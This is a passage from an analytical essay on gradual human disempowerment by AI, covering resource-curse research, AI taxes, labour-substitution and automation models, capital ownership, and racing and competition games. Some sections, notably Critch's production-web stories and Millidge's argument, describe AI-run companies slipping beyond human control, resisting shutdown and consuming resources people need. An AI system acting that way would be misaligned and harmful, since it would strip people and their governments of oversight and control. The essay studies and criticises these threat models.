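If good institutions protected Norway, they should also protect other democracies that find oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 developing countries with a weighted mix of similar countries, as Eibl and Hertog did. In most of them, democracy ended up weaker than in the comparison mix, by 8% on average. India and Colombia, the only two that had been strong democracies before finding oil, showed no significant change.

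Masi and Ricciuti measured changes in democracy from the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer, and compared countries with what would probably have happened otherwise. Drago and Laine inaccurately summarise this study as finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil. Brazil, for example, became much more democratic over the period.

The study is also weaker evidence that democracy protects people than it looks. Natural resources made up only about 2% of India's GDP and 7% of Colombia's in the years before the peak, compared with 40% in the Republic of Congo and 48% in Gabon. Neither democracy relied on one source of income as heavily as countries might rely on AI. Some of the negative results are doubtful too. Vietnam's peak came in 1975, the year the communists won the war, so it surely remained a one-party state partly for reasons other than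 oil. Its comparison mix also consists mainly of Bulgaria and Mali.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies had attributed to oil the effects of other differences between countries. Something in a country's history, for example, might have made it both autocratic and dependent on oil. They collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy.

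Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo's finding held before the 1970s but not since. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year were counted as having significant oil.

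Their explanation is that until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and for the first time had the money to buy support and keep taxes low. If this is right, AI income would affect a government in the same way only if the government collected it. In many countries, workers may instead lose income to AI companies based abroad, which would leave the state poor rather than independent of its citizens.

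Later research mostly supports the view that resource wealth does political harm. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied widely between regions. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* isolates the effect of oil by using differences in geology, which politics can't change. It estimates that oil production holds back democracy and increases corruption but also raises GDP per person. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major resource discoveries since 1950 and found higher incomes, more education and fewer infant deaths, but weaker democratic institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that researchers still don't agree that a political resource curse exists, but that substantial evidence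 shows great oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive.

Many older studies did find that natural resources harm health and education. Eibl and Hertog point out that most of these studies compared oil states with other countries of the same GDP per person. Oil raises GDP quickly, so to do well in this comparison, a country that was poor a generation ago has to match the schools and hospitals of countries that have been rich for much longer.

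Oil therefore seems to reduce people's influence more reliably than it lowers their living standards. That is closer to relative disempowerment than to the destitution that Drago and Laine describe. Oil states are only a partial test, though, because they have all still needed people to run them.

### Pensioners

Governments look after many people they don't need as workers, which a state that cared only about its financial return would not do. Most pensioners will never work again, yet rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, as well as a great deal on older people's healthcare. Governments also support people whose disabilities have always kept them from working.

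Drago and Laine can reply that pensioners vote, and in most rich countries they vote more than young people do. This is the political reason in the first step of their argument. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from other people's usefulness. They earned their pensions by working, and today's workers accept the cost partly because they expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, there would be no contributions to reward and no workers to fund pensions.

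Both replies are reasonable, but they also imply that need isn't the only reason institutions serve people. If they are right, votes and a sense of fairness can secure 8% of GDP for people whose work nobody needs. The example of pensioners can't show whether votes would be enough in a country that needed hardly anyone.

Small Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar are probably the closest cases, because they could manage without much of their citizens' labour. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, and the state employs most citizens who have jobs, often on generous terms. Citizens live well but have much less political security. In 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. These states can also afford generosity more easily because they have few citizens and a great deal of oil.

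### Taxing AI while voters still matter

One response to the risk that governments will lose interest in their citizens is to commit them to policies now. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass AI taxes before they "lose all incentives to do so". The three favour a token tax, which would add a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, a customer would pay $0.10 in tax on $1 of use. Governments would tax only final consumption, so a business that bought AI services as an input wouldn't pay.

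They take the case for a new source of revenue from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who give a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 10% cuts maximum labour tax revenue from about 46% of GDP to less than 10%. The government would then have to tax something else to pay for what it already does.

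Countries could collect a token tax where people use AI, even if the company and its data centres are elsewhere, but enforcing it would be harder. Companies could under-report tokens, and outsiders can't yet reliably check the count without access to the companies' systems. If a firm runs a freely available model on its own machines, it buys no tokens, so there would be no sale to tax. The US has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that groups of countries act together.

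Even a tax that worked perfectly would give governments the means to support people without giving them a reason to, and it could weaken the reason they have now. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state taxes AI and distributes the proceeds, it stops depending on its citizens for money and they start depending on it. A government that lived on token taxes would be close to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work.

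Passing the tax early helps only if later governments keep to it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that the tax could start only once AI profits or growth become very large. This delay would make the law harder to preserve, because it would have no beneficiaries to defend it while governments' incentives were changing.

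An early tax is still better than a late one, since Norway's experience suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter. It would be safer to start payments early, while they are still small, and to make them directly to people as a legal right. Millions of voters would then notice a cut. But they would also need to be able to vote out the government responsible, which no tax can guarantee.

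## Whether AI would end the need for human work

Companies and governments can stop depending on workers only if something else can do the work at a similar cost. In the past, machines mostly couldn't. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to run them, so machines made workers more valuable. Premise 2 is that AI, with the help of robots, could do the work that earlier machines couldn't.

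Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between AI and human work is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of AI leads firms to use 2% more AI relative to human work. If the elasticity is zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. If it is infinite, AI and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The labour share depends heavily on this elasticity.

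### Lower shares, higher wages

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses a simple model in which

output = K^a × Z^(1−a)

K is physical capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and a is the share of income that goes to its owners. Z combines human work H and AI work A:

Z = (H^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If firms pay for each input according to what an extra unit of it adds to output, then

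labour share = (1 − a) × H^ρ ÷ (H^ρ + A^ρ)

When the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive, and more AI lowers the labour share. But wages can still rise, because AI also increases the output that people get a share of. When K and H are fixed, the wage is proportional to Z^(1−a−ρ), so more AI lowers it only if ρ is greater than 1 − a, meaning the elasticity is above 1/a.

Suppose a is 0.3, so this threshold is about 3.3. K and human work stay at 1 unit each, and AI grows from 1 unit to 9.

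| Elasticity | Labour share before | Labour share after | Change in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 63% | +51% | +172% |
| 2 | 35% | 17.5% | +164% | +32% |
| 5 | 35% | 10% | +192% | −14% |
| Perfect substitutes | 35% | 7% | +209% | −38% |

At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so AI's term in Z grows from √1 = 1 to √9 = 3. People's part of the total falls from a half to a quarter, which halves the labour share. Z grows from (1 + 1)² = 4 to (1 + 3)² = 16, and output therefore grows by a factor of 4^0.7, or about 2.64. Half of 2.64 is 1.32, a wage increase of 32%. With perfect substitutes, Z grows only from 2 to 10, but people's part of it falls from a half to a tenth. The labour share drops by 80% and wages by 38%. (The labour share starts as low as 35% only because the example begins with equal amounts of AI and human work.)

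So workers can get richer while the economy comes to depend on them much less. An elasticity of substitution of 2 would fit this kind of relative disempowerment, but absolute disempowerment would require something closer to perfect substitution.

Even then, wages fall only if K stays fixed. If investors build enough offices, vehicles and power stations for K to grow in step with Z, output grows fivefold with perfect substitutes. Labour's share of output drops to a fifth of its old level, so wages stay where they started. At an elasticity of 2, wages double. Wages are therefore most likely to fall if AI grows faster than everything it works with, or if it needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land.

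Wabenga Yango calls an elasticity above the threshold empirically implausible. Direct estimates for AI are scarce, so this judgement rests on estimates for capital and labour in general, most of which lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with some as high as 1.3. These estimates are weak evidence against premise 2 because they come from decades in which machines needed people to operate them. An AI agent that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for a worker than a lathe is, and the elasticity could rise as agents improve.

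### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any of them limits output, and people who do what machines can't are scarce and well paid.

But automation also crowds people into fewer tasks. Eventually the remaining tasks can't absorb everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to the return on a machine doing the same work. In the model, this happens when the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks exceeds the ratio of capital to labour. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. Without further investment, wages would therefore fall to this level before full automation, once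 machines could do about 82% of tasks.

They simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace indefinitely.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years.** Wages collapse after about 3 years.
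- **A burst of automation, then slow progress.** Wages collapse early but start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.

With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units at the start to 0.5, while the economy grows faster than any in history.

These results depend on assumptions about how many hard tasks there are and how hard they get, which nobody knows. The optimistic scenario is also fragile. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor loses its scarcity value after 25 years.

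*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives a more detailed model of the US economy up to 2030, with a modest, a substantial and an extreme path. All three paths start from a labour share of 60%, a conventional figure for the whole economy (the official 52.8% covers only businesses). The share falls to 59.4% on the modest path, 56.1% on the substantial path and 45.2% on the extreme one, according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026). On the extreme path, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches almost 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

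GDP on that path is also 32% higher than it would be without AI, so total pay is almost unchanged (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The central point of *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) is that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. But the effect on wages differs widely by occupation. NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* gives the changes as −11.5% in cognitive occupations, such as office and professional work, and +33.6% in all others. The second figure depends on robots not taking over physical work in the meantime, and the model covers only the automation of cognitive work. Even so, employers would not pay 45% of national income to workers they did not need. If premise 2 comes true in full, it will probably be after 2030.

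### Competing with dead programmers

In most of these models, better technology makes the economy bigger, but *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes how it could eventually make everyone poorer. In its model, capital and computer code produce "corn", which stands for anything machines can make, and people produce "prayers", which stand for human services. Young people work either as programmers or in the prayer sector, save part of their income, and spend everything in old age.

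When code in the model starts to last longer, programmers' work becomes more valuable and wages at first rise by 7.6%. But old code accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with code written by earlier ones. Wages end up 24.8% below their starting level. Because young people earn less, they save less, and they spend much of their savings on old code, so the stock of capital falls by 65%. National income peaks at 7.8% above its starting level and ends 4.2% below it. The labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. People who are young when the boom begins gain a lot, while later generations are worse off than if nobody had improved the code. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline takes generations.

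The result depends heavily on saving. In this simulation, the young save 20% of their resources. If they save 85% instead, national income ends up 16.8% higher, wages fall by only 2.2%, and later generations gain. Other sources of saving, such as bequests, foreign investors or a government fund, could have the same effect. Benzell and colleagues agree that well-designed redistribution would prevent the loss. They show that growth doesn't automatically protect people from losing wages, because growth depends partly on investment funded from wages. But the owners of AI companies seem more likely to invest too much than too little, so underinvestment is one of the less likely ways for AI to make people poor.

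### One job at a time, or whole companies at once

The models discussed so far leave out companies, which would determine much of how quickly people lose their jobs. In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others.

In their example, six coders are strong at coding and weak at writing, and six writers are the reverse. Each scores 1.8 for competence alone, but a balanced team scores 5, because the members cover for one another's weaknesses. An AI system that scored 3 would beat each of these people individually. But copies of it would produce less per head than the mixed team if they coordinated no better, since they would all have the same weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rely on comparisons between an AI model and a single worker to predict who will be replaced.

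Coordination decides how large a company can usefully grow. In the example,

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the company's members. At the coders' and writers' score of 0.75, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. From 1 upwards there is no limit, because each additional member helps the others more than they get in one another's way. People run into limits of memory and attention and have careers of their own to think about, but identical copies of a model can pass on their complete working state and might get past 1.

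AI could therefore displace workers gradually or suddenly. Where AI joins companies that people run, it replaces workers bit by bit. If companies made up almost entirely of AI can outcompete human ones, whole workforces may lose their jobs at about the same time. This could follow a small improvement in how well AI systems coordinate, after years in which employment figures hardly changed.

Imas and Koh's team think poor coordination between AI agents helps explain why AI has had little effect on employment so far. They cite 2025 research in which systems of several agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI has had thousands of agents work in parallel on open mathematical problems, though its researchers still find it hard to get them to divide up the work. The team's own model is a set of scenarios with numbers chosen for convenience,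 so it can't predict when any sudden change would come. But it suggests that slow change so far is weak evidence that change will stay slow.

### Hiring in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other groups, after accounting for changes that affected a whole company. A revision with more data, announced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in August 2026, found that the gap had widened to 19%, but that there was no widespread displacement.

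Looking within companies rules out some other explanations, such as a fall in an employer's sales, but not causes that particularly affect junior staff in exposed jobs. Software companies, for example, hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The gap also doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs. If young people who can't find work as programmers become nurses instead, employment falls on one side of the comparison and rises on the other.

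Employers report little effect so far. Noahpinion's *Roundup #78* quotes a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms use AI, but more than 80% had seen no impact on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Based on the payroll records and the survey, AI has plausibly reduced employment of young people in some exposed jobs, but it is unlikely to have reduced overall employment by much. Both sources cover how employers use AI today, whereas premise 2 is about what AI could replace. A very capable system can have little effect on employment while companies are still working out how to use it.

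### Why people might still be needed

A classic argument that AI won't cause mass unemployment is based on comparative advantage, the principle that it makes sense to specialise in whatever you give up least to do. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons, and a person can write 1 report or teach 1 lesson. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only 1. As long as there isn't enough AI to do everything, the AI should write and the person should teach. The economist Noah Smith defended a version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024).

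The argument is correct that people would still have work, but it doesn't follow that the work would pay a living wage. A school will pay the teacher no more than an AI lesson costs, which is the price of 5 reports. If computing becomes so cheap that a report costs one cent, the teacher earns at most 5 cents a lesson. Food wouldn't get cheaper in proportion, and might get more expensive if data centres compete with farms for land and energy. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but their numbers still fell. The US had 25 million working horses a century ago, according to Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, and now has fewer than 7 million horses of any kind.

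Another objection is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones calls these tasks "weak links". People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour project instantly, people can finish ten times as many projects, but further improvements in AI at that part of the work won't increase output. Weak links are a strong reason to expect slow change, and they make the people who do the remaining hour very valuable. But Korinek and Suh's model already includes weak links, and wages in it still collapse when too many people compete for too few remaining tasks.

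New kinds of work may also appear. *The end of work not yet maybe not ever*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cites research that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. That is a good reason not to look only at the jobs AI threatens, but it is less reassuring if AI can learn the new jobs as quickly as people can. Korinek and Suh suggest that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging. Kotlikoff similarly criticizes the model that many economists prefer for assuming that only people can invent new tasks.

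The objection that people will still want human service is harder to dismiss, because no technical progress can make a machine human. Many people may always want a human priest, nurse or judge. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. It is uncertain how many would be enough. *Robots Are Us* models an economy in which prayers cannot be automated and people spend a fixed share of their money on them. The price of a prayer still falls by 43.4%, because so many former programmers move into the prayer sector.

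Which jobs stay human also matters for the wider argument. A country with human judges, soldiers and tax officials would still depend on people who can refuse an order, even if its labour share were tiny. If everyone instead worked as massage therapists and musicians for the owners of AI companies, the labour share might be sizeable, but a strike would threaten hardly anything the state needs. People could therefore keep their jobs and wages without keeping the leverage that premise 1 is about. Laws could reserve the jobs with the most leverage for humans, but employers have little commercial reason to keep humans in them.

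### Living off ownership

People who lose their wages could live on what they own instead, but most people own very little. The richest 10% of American households hold around 90% of the shares that households own. Ownership could replace wages for most people only after a great deal of redistribution.

The economy would produce plenty to redistribute. NDTV Profit reports that in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been without AI. No country has made transfers on this scale to people displaced by technology, but rich countries already spend nearly as much on public pensions.

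*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. As AI becomes more productive, wages rise faster than GDP for those who build AI, rise in line with GDP for those whom AI helps but can't replace, and fall for those it can replace. The gains are large enough for taxes on the builders to leave everyone better off. The tax rate needed to keep replaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first and later falls, because the economy grows faster than the cost. The rate has to keep rising if all workers are to gain equally. If one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits raises too little in the early years, when the first workers lose out.

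These results depend on the assumption that AI always needs people to build it. The model has no other capital, so in competitive markets all income goes to workers, including those who build AI. If AI systems built AI instead, most of the income would go to the owners of computers. Governments may find these owners harder to tax than engineers because capital moves abroad more easily.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel began a wide debate about the owners of capital with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate because owners reinvest their returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when adding capital without adding workers lowered the return on capital. But they think he will probably be right once machines can replace workers, because adding capital will then no longer lower its return in this way.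 If capital earns 10% a year, a family that reinvests all its returns will be four times as rich after 30 years as one that started with the same amount and spent half its returns. Families with nothing to invest will have no wages to save. Trammell and Patel recommend steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid them by moving their money abroad.

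Some critics object that the tax would discourage investment, which in Korinek and Suh's model keeps wages up while people still have work. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more fundamental objection in *Dos Capital* (2026), that the debate about how to divide the wealth assumes people will still control it and property rights will survive once AI does all the work.

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) that capital owners would probably lose control of their capital. Millidge compares people who live off an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth when industrialisation began and still lost their dominance to merchants and manufacturers. Owning capital involves choosing investments and managers, and noticing when a manager is cheating. AI systems would be much better at this than the owners, who would come to rely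 on them for everything, and new wealth would go to whoever could use it best.

The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations by moving their money into railways and bonds, and anyone can now buy an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large company and takes almost no skill to own. Unlike the manufacturers, AI systems can't own property under present law. The economist Robin Hanson has long pointed to retired people, who keep their savings although younger people could easily overpower them. Robbing pensioners would undermine the property law that everyone else relies on, and Hanson expects the same law to protect people in an economy run by machines.

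Hanson's argument works as long as whoever holds power needs a system of property that covers ordinary people. Workers who expect to retire have a reason to respect pensioners' savings, but AI systems and their controllers would lack that reason. Rulers have also taken property selectively without bringing down the whole system. Henry VIII seized England's monasteries in the 1530s, and the market in land flourished afterwards because the Crown sold much of what it had taken.

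Even secure ownership can give people an income without much say in how companies are run. Someone who owns shares in an index fund benefits from the profits of thousands of companies but usually cannot vote in any of them, because the fund's managers cast the votes. If everyone held an equal stake in the AI economy through such a fund, they might live very well, but the managers, or the AI systems advising them, would decide what the companies did.

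## How competition can lead to results that nobody wants

Premise 3 is that competition pushes companies and states to hand important decisions to AI even when they would all rather keep people in charge. A two-player game shows how this can happen.

### Dropping human review

Suppose two insurers use AI to decide claims, and each employs people to review the decisions. Review catches mistakes, but it costs money and makes customers wait. The table gives one insurer's yearly profit, in invented numbers.

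| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer keeps review** | 10 | 4 |
| **Insurer drops review** | 13 | 7 |

Dropping review earns an insurer 3 more whatever its rival does: 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops it. Both therefore drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. An insurer that drops review alone gains mainly by taking customers from the other. When both drop it, those gains cancel out and the mistakes remain. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Basu applied to AI. Even an insurer that foresees this outcome earns more by dropping review.

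The result depends on the payoffs. If both insurers earned 11 without review, they would prefer to drop it, and any harm would fall on customers. They would then lobby against a law requiring review, whereas in the game above they should welcome one.

Playing the game every year can change the outcome. Suppose each insurer keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Dropping review first now earns an insurer 3 extra this year but costs it 3 in every later year, so keeping review pays if the insurer values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If the rival needs two years to notice, that threshold rises from half to about 71%. Repetition makes it possible for both to keep review but doesn't guarantee it, because two insurers that each expect the other to drop review will still both drop it.

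Liability works more reliably. If an insurer without review can expect to pay more than 3 a year in damages, keeping review is more profitable whatever the rival does. A legal requirement with a fine above 3 has the same effect, but a promise with no penalty doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar trap, in which companies replace workers with AI and then lose sales because those workers have less to spend. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and replacing one worker saves a company 30 but costs the industry 50 in sales. The company bears only a tenth of that loss, or 5, so it gains 25. If all ten companies do the same, each saves 30 but loses 50. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole loss itself.

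In this model, a basic income or a tax on profits doesn't slow automation, because neither changes what a company gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on each automated task does change that gain, so it slows automation. The size of the problem depends on how much of the lost spending returns to the industry. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. That assumption is extreme, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax it. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, companies automate too little instead of too much.

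### Racing to be first

Competition can also make AI developers careless about safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. The number e measures enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

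Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds x to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

with s capped at 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, while a small gain in speed helps it as much as before.

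The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. The exception for adding teams is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

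That result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, so public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

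In the original model, teams also choose their level of safety once and never react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Impatience makes racing more likely, and so does secrecy, because a company that can hide its progress builds a bigger lead before its rival responds.

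Models of competition between countries also reach different conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country wants to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The countries race almost by definition, because their payoffs don't include disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff too, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

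The players in these models hold back because they fear a shared disaster, but gradual disempowerment gives them much less reason for that fear. An AI that might escape next year threatens its developer's profits, while a slow loss of influence by workers and voters doesn't and may even raise them. The players are therefore least likely to restrain themselves when the harm is the kind described in premise 3.

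*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They were playing a game, though, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider.

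Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate how much a common rule would slow a race between three AI laboratories and reduce its danger. Without the rule, the laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same share of computing for research at all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to make the laboratories race at that speed, so the model can't be used to predict how fast real laboratories will go.

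It also compares remedies. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Safety audits don't slow the race at all, since each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. But if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, all would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information is dangerous because a leader who knows that a rival is close becomes reckless. Sharing the discoveries themselves would prevent any laboratory from having a lead.

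### Why the order of automation may not matter

It makes no difference which insurer drops review first. Once one has done so, the other must choose between 4 and 7. Critch's name for this sort of thing is a "robust agent-agnostic process": it carries on when someone interferes with one part of it, and it hardly matters who performs which step. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes the point by telling the production web story in four versions:

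- Software replaces managers first. One of the automated companies then develops software that does the engineering.
- Software replaces engineers first, and an automated company uses it to build a manager.
- Banks automate and keep up with the companies, where in the first version the companies had abandoned them as too slow. Governments demand detailed reports on how the companies benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or fall behind.
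- Everything happens within a couple of years, through software organisations that trade in a digital currency and hand out free houses, which makes people reluctant to oppose them.

The same competitive pressure drives all four versions, and each ends with machines using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) adds that automated companies would prefer to deal with one another because they can close deals faster. A company that kept its human managers would then be under pressure from its suppliers and customers as well as its rivals. If this is right, protecting one occupation from automation would change the order of events but not the outcome.

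The four versions illustrate this claim but don't test it, since Critch wrote all the endings. Besides competition, all four involve governments failing. In the third, officials find that they can't shut the companies down without a civil war. The order of automation could matter a great deal. A country that automated its factories first and its police, courts and regulators last would take longer to lose the people who could enforce a limit than one that did the reverse. It is also disputed whether companies run by AI loyal to their shareholders would behave like this at all.

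Critch has since put more weight on a different cause. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* predicts that between 1% and 10% of people will knowingly accept an economy that no longer serves humans, and will gain power as it grows. Some people would then want this result, and an agreement among reluctant competitors wouldn't stop them.

### Short time horizons

A company with no rivals might drop human review too. Suppose review costs 1 million a quarter and prevents a scandal that would cost 30 million three years from now. Review is well worth its total cost of 12 million. But a manager whose bonus depends on the next four quarters can save 4 million by dropping it, and may have left before the scandal happens.

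Managers do make choices like this. In a 2005 survey of American financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 55% said they would delay a project to meet an earnings target even if it cost the company some value. Elections can have a similar effect. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward governments for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

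Impatience also makes competition more harmful. The two insurers can keep restraining themselves only if they care enough about later years, and a manager who expects to leave soon does not care enough about them.

Kulveit and colleagues call companies' reluctance to train people for work that AI may soon do "anticipatory disinvestment". Students can be reluctant to train for such work too. Suppose training as a claims reviewer costs a student 100 and raises their pay by 15 a year, so it pays for itself in seven years. A student who expects AI to take over the work in five years would count on getting back only 75 and would sensibly study something else, even if that looks impatient. If enough students do this, the forecast comes partly true even if the AI is worse than they expected. Longer-term bonuses for managers wouldn't solve this problem, but paid training or a guaranteed job might.

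Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that the main cause of disempowerment in government is "policy myopia", the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Sahoo predicts that AI systems will amplify whatever grabs attention, that constant crises will wear out the experts who work on prevention, and that governments will then be stuck with AI systems built around outdated values.

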